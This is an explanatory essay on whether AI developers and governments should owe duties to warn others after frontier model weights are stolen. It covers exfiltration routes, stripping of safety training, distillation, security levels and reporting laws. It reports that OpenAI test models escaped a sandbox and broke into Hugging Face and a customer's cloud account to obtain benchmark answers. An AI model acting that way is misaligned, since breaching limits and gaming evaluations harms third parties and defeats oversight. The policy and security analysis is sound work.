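# Duties to warn and assist after the theft of frontier AI model weights

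## What is stolen when model weights are stolen, and who might need to know

Duties to warn and assist after the theft of AI model weights are obligations that some people would place on AI companies and governments. A duty to notify would require a company or state that learns of the theft of a dangerous model, or has good evidence that a theft is coming, to warn within a set time others whom the model could harm. A duty to assist would also require it to help them when they ask, or at least to answer them promptly. People who agree that a warning would be useful still disagree about who should owe it to whom. Some would leave the decision to the companies. Others want a law that makes a company report to its own government, or a treaty that makes states warn each other. Some think a separate treaty would be unwise or useless.

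### What the thief gets

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that they determine how the model processes information, recognises patterns and produces answers. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) has enough weights to fill terabytes of storage, but a computer can copy them like any other files.

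*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, explains why model weights matter more than anything else a developer owns. To build the same model from scratch, a rival needs the training data, the algorithms and enormous computing power. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use a stolen copy, a thief needs only the computing power to run it and the model's architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Running a model of that period cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words), but to run a model that takes up terabytes, the thief has to own or rent servers full of specialised chips.

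Someone who steals only the weights can run and adapt the model, but may know little about how to train its successor. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes the knowledge needed to make such models as scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

A developer that offers a model over the internet protects it partly with filters and monitoring on its own servers, which a thief does not get by stealing the weights. The developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. The stolen weights keep the effects of this training, but a thief can undo them. The evidence comes mostly from open-weight models, which anyone may download. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list the methods: train the model further on harmful material, reverse the earlier safety training, or delete the code that blocks misuse.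 They report that developers get much better protection by removing harmful material from the training data, since the model then never learns the dangerous skill. This is of little use where customers pay for that same skill, as with a model that finds flaws in software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that whoever removes the safeguards could then distribute the unrestricted version widely.

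Nobody can recover stolen weights the way police recover a stolen painting, because the owner still has the original and every copy works equally well. With open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues note, hosting sites can remove a file and so stop casual users, but anyone who has saved it privately keeps it. A theft may be easier to contain at first, because a state that steals a model for its own advantage has good reason not to share it, and for a while there may be only one stolen copy in one place. Even then, nobody could show that the last stolen copy was gone. By contrast, the Nuclear Material Convention, the 1980 treaty that some people would adapt for AI, covers a physical material that searchers can find and return.

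### How weights get out

Exfiltration is the general word for copying weights out of the developer's control. In an outside intrusion, the attacker starts with no access. Nevo and colleagues count 38 lines of attack, and leaving just one open is usually enough to undo a company's security. Many are ordinary, such as a stolen password, outdated software, or a second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine. About a dozen are probably feasible only for states.

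An insider starts with access and needs less skill than an outsider. The experts interviewed by Nevo and colleagues disagreed about much else, but broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Insiders can also have outside help. The report estimates that, against a firm with only everyday security, the most capable criminal groups have a 60 to 80 per cent chance of getting closer to the weights through bribery or an insider's willing cooperation. Insiders and intruders can be hard to tell apart, because an intruder who has taken over an employee's account appears in the logs under the employee's name.

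Weights can also leak without a break-in. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. In both cases somebody with legitimate access passed the files on, so the leaks were more accidental for the developers than for the people who leaked them.

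A model may also copy its own weights to a machine outside the developer's control, which is called self-exfiltration. An incident in July 2026 made this less speculative. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident during an evaluation of its models, which involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* (Monroy, 2026), several models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems to look for the answers to a benchmark. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that they had also got into a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal. The models were not after their own weights, but a model that can do this has several of the skills it would need to copy itself out.

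Distillation, which is also often called theft, copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. The copier sends the model many questions through its public service and trains a different model on the answers, which the copier has to pay for. The original developer can close the accounts involved, but it can't cut off a thief who has the weights. Lohn (2026) says in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US commission on relations with China, that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused China of distillation. He thinks it uncertain whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage forbid it, and mentions a Senate bill on the subject that has "Model Theft" in its title. (Nevo and colleagues list distillation among their lines of attack, but their subject includes mimicking a model as well as copying it.) Distillation is hard to distinguish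 from everyday customer traffic and can go on for months, so a duty to warn that covered it might require more or less continuous warnings, with little in them that a recipient could use.

### The record of known thefts

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though there had been hints. TIME's *Exclusive Report*, from April 2025, describes a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone had learned of an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. The article does not identify the company or the stolen property, which may or may not have been weights.

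The closest thing to a public case since then is a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. In October 2026 the company found that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. By November its investigators had established that the breach reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A Taiwanese news report, *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), describes these as incomplete model weights. So outsiders seem to have reached model weights, but the weights were unfinished and belonged to Fireworks AI's customers. Nothing in the reports suggests that they could endanger the public.

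The lack of publicly known thefts is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Still, the lack of public reports is not evidence that a theft has happened.

### How well the leading developers guard their weights

Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, raised the matter in letters to five AI companies on 30 September 2026. On 4 December the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three of the five security levels RAND proposed in 2024. Each level describes the attacker that a system could probably stop and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

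| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop | Rough size of the attacker's operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has far less money but starts with access |
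| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

In 2024 RAND considered level five out of reach, and defined it cautiously as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop such attacks. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first attempt to write down the level's requirements. The gap just above level three matters more for the two companies. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred operations a year of the kind that level four is meant to stop.

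Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the newspaper's account rests on two people familiar with the assessments and that Reuters could not verify it. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026, which acknowledged that the company's security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The company said that no leading developer had reached the level required. A spokesperson said in ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* that Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. The ynet article also points out that the report contains no evidence of an actual theft by Chinese hackers.

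The levels are judgements, which RAND offers as guidance and not as a formal standard. Its experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the level three measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major power.

Lohn told the commission that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently. He thought they were growing because the best models now help with hacking, and because theft was the only way to try a model such as Anthropic's Mythos, which was then closed to the public. On the other hand, he said that China's strategy puts wide reach ahead of having the most capable model, and that its government keeps American AI services out.

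### Who would warn whom

The developer will often be the first to know about a theft, and the most obvious party for it to warn is its own government. The government has investigative powers that a company lacks, and it can compare traces of the theft with secret intelligence. Laws in California and New York already require some reporting of incidents.

A developer can also warn other companies. A rival may use the same supplier or face the same intruder, and a cloud provider may unknowingly be renting servers to the thief. Such warnings tend to come in stages. Fireworks began telling customers on 7 October, the day after it discovered the breach, that it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Notion, a Fireworks customer, heard of the incident on 2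 November and disconnected from Fireworks, then learned four days later that the intruders might have reached customer data. Fireworks corrected its statement about models on 9 November, almost five weeks after discovering the breach.

Warnings between states become relevant when the servers, the suspects or the likely victims are abroad. A company cannot order foreign police to seize a machine, and it may not know which office to call.

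The last route is from a government to a developer. It is the most likely to provide a warning before the theft, because an intelligence service may learn of a plan that the target cannot see. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have. Lohn proposes that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, tell the companies about threats and use what they report to alert other likely targets.

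A duty to notify also differs from a duty to assist. A company can notify others by sending a message, and it is easy to check whether the message was sent on time. Assistance begins with a request from another party and may require engineers, court orders or a share of scarce computing power. The duty to assist would often fall on a party that lost nothing, such as a state where the thief's servers are located.

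### A hypothetical case

Suppose a frontier developer has a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and someone uses an administrator's account to copy its weights. The developer's security team traces the theft to servers in two other countries. Nobody has seen any harm yet.

The team does not know whether the administrator copied the weights or someone else did using the administrator's password. It cannot tell whether the copy is complete, whether the foreign servers hold the files or only relayed them, or whether anyone has the model running. All three countries count as host states here, one because the developer is there and the other two because the weights may be. The governments of those two may not know that anything has happened. Others who might need to know are the makers of widely used software, whose flaws the model could find faster than the makers can repair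 them, and the hospitals, banks and public offices that run it. For most of these people, the first sign of trouble would be an attack. The next morning, the developer can truthfully tell them only the name of the model, the time of the copying and two foreign addresses.

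## The case for voluntary warnings

People who favour voluntary warnings would let a developer whose model weights have been stolen choose whom to tell and when. They expect a company to say more, and sooner, if what it says can't get it into legal trouble.

### Why a duty might produce fewer warnings

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that large AI developers support, makes the most careful version of this argument in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). The paper distinguishes sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from reporting, which a company does because a defined event has happened and an authority wants to know about it. Sharing depends on trust, and the Forum thinks it quickly loses its value if participants fear that what they say will bring a penalty or a lawsuit, or help a competitor.

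Suppose a security engineer notices an administrator's account copying files at three in the morning. If the event has no legal consequences, the engineer can call a counterpart at a rival firm that afternoon and ask whether anyone there has seen the same network addresses. If a statute covers such events, the lawyers will first want to decide whether it covers this one, because their answer may start the time limit for reporting and anything in writing may come up later in an investigation. Their safest advice is to write little and tell only people who have to know. The Forum warns in particular against rules under which merely taking part in a sharing scheme could trigger a duty to report.

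This argument is more about legal risk than about duties. A legislature can remove much of the lawyers' worry by adding a safe harbour to a reporting duty, a rule that nobody may use a report against the party that made it. The Forum does not oppose compulsory reporting either, but it wants narrow definitions of what a company must report, and its members are among the companies that would have to report.

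Another problem is that a company may not know the cause or the full damage in the first days. The Forum argues that if a deadline assumes it does, the company will either send something unreliable or carry an unrealistic burden. Fireworks AI, for example, later had to correct its first statement to customers. Near misses and false alarms are even harder to cover in a statute. The Forum would leave them to voluntary channels, and many credible threats would look much like them at first. But these problems are not a reason to reject a short first notice that contains only what the company knows. The developer in the hypothetical case could send the model's name, the time of the copying and the two foreign addresses by early morning.

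Fixed rules also become outdated. A legislator drafting a law on stolen weights in 2024 would have had little reason to think of a model that breaks into another company to look up the answers to a test. Companies can amend an agreement among themselves as soon as they see a new kind of attack. This is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a statute but a weaker reason to have no statute, since a legislature can let an agency update the definitions.

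### What the developers tell each other

The Forum already runs the kind of private channel it argues for. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and in March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of frontier models. As of May 2026, the participants were those four companies plus Amazon and Meta. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was taking part.

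The agreement covers flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; capabilities that could cause large-scale harm; and threats, by which the Forum means "unauthorized access or manipulation". A threat report might describe a likely attacker, a method or the technical traces of an intrusion. The developer in the hypothetical case could therefore pass the two foreign addresses to the other members, who could search their own logs for them. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve detection, prepare for an incident or repair weaknesses in their own systems. Several members also make widely used software, and would want to know if someone had a stolen model that could find flaws in it.

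Hospitals, banks and foreign governments would receive no warning through the Frontier Model Forum. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* describes sharing with other AI companies and with governments as a plan. The update does not mention any deadline for members or any obligation to tell each other about a theft.

The channel's effectiveness is also hard to judge. The Forum reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and safety protocols, and that this has led to concrete improvements. It gives no numbers and describes no warning about an intruder. The Forum's executive director said in testimony that the private channel also carries threat intelligence (Meserole 2026). Confidentiality presumably makes the members candid, but it also means that outsiders have only the Forum's word for this.

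The clearest example of members using the channel against a common attacker concerns distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* compares the arrangement to threat-sharing in cybersecurity, where a company that spots an attack pattern flags it for the others.

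### What the government offers in return

A government can encourage developers to share warnings by sharing its own. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the secretaries of war and energy and two intelligence chiefs 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint exercises, better security for data centres and help with vetting staff. A developer worried about insiders has good reason to want help with vetting, because it cannot check applicants against intelligence files itself.

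The memorandum requires nothing from the companies in exchange, and a government could make the same offer to companies under a legal duty. The trade favours the voluntary approach only if companies are also more open with an agency that cannot punish them. That is plausible, but the memorandum is not evidence for it.

Two months earlier, on 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had issued a memo about distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes its main promise, to "[s]hare information with U.S. AI companies" about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation, "including the tactics employed and actors involved". The office also promised to help companies coordinate their defences and to develop best practices with them. The memo is a non-binding statement of policy. In it, only the government promises to share information, and only about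 distillation, so an agency that learned of a plan to steal weights could keep quiet without breaking that promise.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would set up a voluntary mechanism for owners of closed models to share information with the Department of Commerce, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 a week after its introduction. Despite the word "theft" in its title, this bill too is about distillation.

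On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a detailed warning in a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the agencies named six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies advised developers to get better at spotting unusual accounts and prompts, to alter answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and to share more intelligence with cloud platforms and companies that resell access to models. They also called for "effective information-sharing, spanning the U.S. government, private industry, and allied nations". WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026) passed the warning on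 to American water utilities two days later.

No one had a duty to do any of this, and the advisory was specific enough to act on. But it came only in September, although Anthropic had publicly named three of the six companies in February and reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The warning was still worth having because distillation goes on for months. One that late would help less after a theft of weights, because a thief needs to copy them only once.

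A company can also easily admit that its model was distilled, because the blame falls on a foreign competitor and the admission may lead to sanctions against that competitor. A developer that reports the theft of its weights has to tell customers, investors and possibly a court that its own security failed. The cooperation of 2026 therefore shows that rivals can share information when they want to, but it is much weaker evidence that they would want to after a theft.

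### What the companies have promised

Most leading developers publish a safety policy on how they will handle dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies. Eleven include measures meant to prevent the theft of model weights. How companies will respond after a theft is a separate question. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, searched for pledges to notify governments and for signs that companies share information with each other. The table gives its findings as of November 2025.

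| Company | Operative words on telling a government | What sets the pledge off | Sharing with other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "We will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" | A model needs more protection than the second tier of the company's safeguards | Forum agreement |
| Google DeepMind | "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" | A model reaches a critical capability level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk" to public safety | Forum agreement |
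| OpenAI | None found | – | Forum agreement |
| Meta | None found | – | Forum agreement |
| xAI | None found | – | No public evidence |

Neither pledge mentions theft. Anthropic's is firmer, but it requires notice when a model becomes dangerous, which may be long before anyone steals it, and it promises nothing after that notice. Google's could cover a theft, since the risk from a stolen dangerous model is almost entirely unmitigated. But Google only "aims" to share information, and only where Google itself judges that sharing "will facilitate safety of frontier AI".

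OpenAI told the Institute that it had plans for responding to incidents, with staff on call and close coordination among its research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams, all inside the company. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the most concrete answer, saying that it had a "24-hour communication protocol and points of contact with relevant government agencies" for particular kinds of risk. Companies revise these policies often (Google's was already in its third version), so any of them may since have added something about theft.

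The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the rest. Companies should also make sure their models do not hack into other systems. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

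None of those terms covers stolen weights or warning anyone, although an auditor might well notice that a company has no plan for either. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies would police each other. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out that the companies do not have to publish their audit results, which will make the policing difficult.

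A stricter kind of self-regulation may follow. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the body is modelled on the American regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms. Such a body could require its members to warn one another and penalise those that did not, in which case only membership would be voluntary.

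### The antitrust worry

Competing companies take a legal risk when they exchange information, because courts may see the exchange as a step towards restraining competition. Just Security reports that in April the companies were still sharing only limited information about distillation through the Forum, because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The article's author thinks that narrow exchanges about attackers and their techniques would probably survive in court, where judges weigh an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition. But a company's lawyers would have to work through each case, which would be slow if they were cautious.

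Antitrust is less of a worry when companies share information about an ordinary break-in. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated in 2014 that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Congress went further in 2015 with a law that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, lets private companies share information about cyber threats with each other and with the federal government, and shields them from antitrust liability when they do. The law was designed for information such as an intruder's addresses and methods. Information about a distiller, who looks like a paying customer, fits the law less well.

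This protection keeps expiring. When it lapsed in 2025, Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* advised that the legal risk had grown, especially for sharing between private companies. Alger (2026), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, reports that the House has approved an extension only until 11 December 2026. If a company discovers a theft during a lapse, its lawyers may again have to work through each case. Keeping warnings voluntary therefore still requires Congress to pass a law and keep it in force.

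A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 has probably made those lawyers more careful. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the merged company that owns xAI) in a federal court in California. According to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers claim that the companies' leaders publicly agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions worth less. Their evidence is mainly an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September, and his rivals' approving replies the same day. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

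The suit shows that rivals can be sued over very little contact, although it does not concern warnings about theft, and passing on an intruder's address does not make anyone's product worse. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that his company saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

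A Just Security article calls for new guidance from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission first, then a statutory safe harbour for a list of AI security risks. For theft, guidance alone might be enough if it made clear that the 2014 statement covers the traces left by someone who has stolen model weights.

### OpenAI's silence in 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff that April and also told the board, but they did not tell the FBI or the public. The public learned of the breach from the *New York Times* in July 2024.

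According to the newspaper's sources, the company's executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also did not consider the incident a threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

Some employees worried that a state such as China could steal the company's technology in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him, and the two sides dispute why. The company rejected his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined.

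OpenAI's reasons are not foolish, but the second depends on a guess about who the hacker was, which the FBI was better placed to check. Nobody outside the company knew about the guess, so no outsider could correct it. Other developers might also have wanted to look for the same intruder.

Defenders of voluntary warnings can fairly reply that OpenAI had no obvious organisation to warn. The Forum did not yet exist, and its sharing agreement was two years away. Today the hacker's methods would fit the agreement's category of threats. Developers also now disclose some failures more readily. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems, although California already had a reporting law by then, so these are not clear examples of voluntary disclosure. But an OpenAI executive who in 2026 held the same beliefs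 as the executives in 2023 could stay silent again without breaking the Forum agreement. A duty to notify that covered only stolen weights would not have changed the outcome either, because the hacker took conversations.

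## The case for a legal duty to report to one's own government

OpenAI's executives decided in 2023 that the person who had hacked the company had no foreign backing, and nobody outside the company could check. Supporters of a legal duty would require a frontier developer that discovered a theft to tell its own government within a set time, whether or not it thought the government needed to know.

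### Who knows, who suffers and who can act

The developer will usually learn of a theft first, but most of the harm will fall on other people. Only a government can get a search warrant or ask another state to seize a server.

A company that reports a theft risks lost customers, lawsuits and embarrassment, while most of the benefit goes to others. Even a well-meaning company is therefore likely to report less than would be best for everyone. A legal duty corrects this by penalizing companies that stay silent. It also treats companies more evenly. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that when reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that say little.

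Arnold and Llerena add that governments understand the technology and its risks much less well than the companies do. Experts disagree about how dangerous the models are, and evidence from real incidents could settle some of those disagreements, but only if someone outside the company hears about the incidents. They would therefore require developers to report model theft even when it has not yet hurt anyone.

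Alejandro Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues for a duty to report by comparing AI with other dangerous work. The United States already has incident regimes for civilian nuclear power, aviation and life-science research that could help someone cause great harm. Ortega calls these sectors "security-critical", counts frontier AI development among them, and proposes a regime in three phases. A developer would first write a "national security case" before deploying a system. It would then have to notify a government agency of any incidents, and the agency would help change the developer's security and safety procedures in response. Most existing AI rules require companies to report incidents but leave the fixes to them.

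However, Ortega's regime concerns deployed systems, and a thief may well prefer a model the developer has not yet released. Arnold and Llerena put more weight on unreleased models. They expect developers to be the first users of their own best systems, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions.

### The rules side by side

The table compares how six sets of rules apply to stolen weights. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, quotes California's reporting clauses and summarises the European ones. The last two rows cover U.S. House bills that have not become law, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

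| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required contents | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Unauthorised access to weights that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | $1 million per violation, large developers only | In force |
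| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days | European AI Office | Chain of events, root cause, corrective measures; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force; enforcement since August 2026 |
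| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Incident graded "relatively major" or worse; no mention of weights | 4 hours for most operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial cyberspace authority; for critical infrastructure, its regulator and the police | System affected, time, type, harm, measures taken, suspected cause; final report within 30 days | Set by the country's cybersecurity laws | In force since November 2025 |
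| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Any unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of weights | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; for the 24-hour notice, law enforcement | Date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, anything regulations add | $1 million per violation per day | In a House committee; sponsors are rewriting it |
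| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Unauthorised access, theft, or an attempt with a credible prospect of success | 7 days; faster if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | Secretary of Commerce | Description, date of discovery, suspected attacker and method, implications for security | $2 million per violation per day | In a House committee |

Illinois has a third state law, SB 315, which according to Arnold and Llerena defines a reportable incident in the same words as the California and New York laws. Any gap in California's definition is therefore in all three.

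California's fine applies only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller developers also have to report, but the penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote does not mention them. For a company just over the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

The European rules bind any company that has used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office gives it a waiver. The thresholds in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act are ten times as high. The five-day deadline comes from the Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta has not, so it must show compliance by other means.

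China's rules have the shortest deadlines and are the least specific to AI. They apply to anyone who runs a network and grade incidents by measures such as economic loss and the amount and sensitivity of the data lost. If a thief copied a developer's weights, the developer could dispute the grade, since it would still have the weights and might have lost no personal data.

SB 53 could also create a duty to report indirectly. It requires each large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it protects its weights, and to follow that framework. If a developer chose to promise in its framework to tell the government about any theft, California could fine it for breaking the promise. The risk of a fine also gives a cautious company a reason to promise very little.

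### Seven words of difference

California's first category of reportable incident is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, "that results in death or bodily injury", according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. The FRONTIER Act repeats the clause almost word for word but omits the requirement of death or bodily injury, which is the main difference between the state laws and the federal bills.

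A government gains most from a report made between the theft and the first attack, but the state laws do not require one in that period, because a theft that has injured nobody does not count as a critical safety incident. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger does not change this, since it applies only to incidents that already qualify. A legislature might still prefer a harm requirement because it keeps reports rare and an injury is easier to recognise than an intrusion.

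Even after a stolen model causes harm, the developer may not know that a report is due. Suppose a criminal gang uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The gang runs the model on its own machines, so nothing about the attack appears in the developer's logs. California's 15-day reporting period could not begin until someone connected the death to the model and the model to the theft.

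Financial damage is even harder to bring within the law. California's second category covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a gang directed the stolen model throughout a billion-dollar attack on banks, the attack would arguably not qualify. The FRONTIER Act's own list also includes help with making a "cyber weapon".

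Arnold and Llerena object to this design in general. They write that if developers have to report only huge damage or loss of life, the government and the public will learn little that they would not already know. They also think it is backwards to make a report depend on facts that only an investigation could establish.

The AI Incident Reporting Act goes further than the FRONTIER Act by including failed attempts, if the developer "reasonably assesses" that they had a credible prospect of success. It also covers a model that seems to be trying to copy its own weights outside a testing environment. Another clause covers near misses in which luck, rather than the developer's safeguards, prevented serious harm, such as when an intruder reaches the weights and then loses the connection. Because the developer makes the first judgement about which failed attempts were credible, the reporting of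 those attempts depends on how sound that judgement is.

### The hypothetical theft under each rule

Suppose the security team in the hypothetical case is sure of the theft by 9 a.m. on a Monday, before anyone has seen any harm.

The developer does not have to file a report in California or Illinois, and would not have to file one in New York after the RAISE Act takes effect. It could wait months before reporting without breaking any of the three laws.

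In Europe, the report is due by Saturday if the developer has signed the Code and has the model on the European market. This is the only rule now in force in the West that would clearly lead to a warning about this theft.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have until nine on Thursday to report the theft. The reporting period starts when it has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The team does not know whether the administrator or an intruder made the copy, or whether the copy is complete, but neither question delays the report, because the copying was unauthorised either way. If the theft poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours, by Tuesday morning. Lawyers might not agree by then on whether it does, because the thief has a tool that could break into hospitals but nobody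 knows whether it is running.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would give the developer until the following Monday to report, or less if the Secretary of Commerce had set a shorter period. The bill also could not work until the Secretary had designated the models and developers it covers, and the Secretary would have 180 days after the law passes to write the rules for designating them.

If the developer were Chinese and the theft reached the required grade, its report could be due by one o'clock on the same Monday.

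The two bills would impose different duties if the facts were slightly different. If the team had caught the intruder with the administrator's password, one step away from the weights, the FRONTIER Act would require nothing, while the AI Incident Reporting Act would probably require a report of a credible attempt. Neither would require a report if the developer had only learned that a foreign group was planning a theft, since a plan is not yet an attempt. The government would already know of the plan if an intelligence service had warned the developer, but the developer might also hear of one from a customer, a supplier or an employee whom someone had tried to bribe.

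### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected a significant breach, carried out from beginning to end by an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own models. According to Arnold and Llerena, it was known by then that OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems, using agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more secret, unreleased model. Researchers had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

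The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the sandbox and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the benchmark. As far as anyone could tell, no human had expressly told them to. Arnold and Llerena call it the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public.

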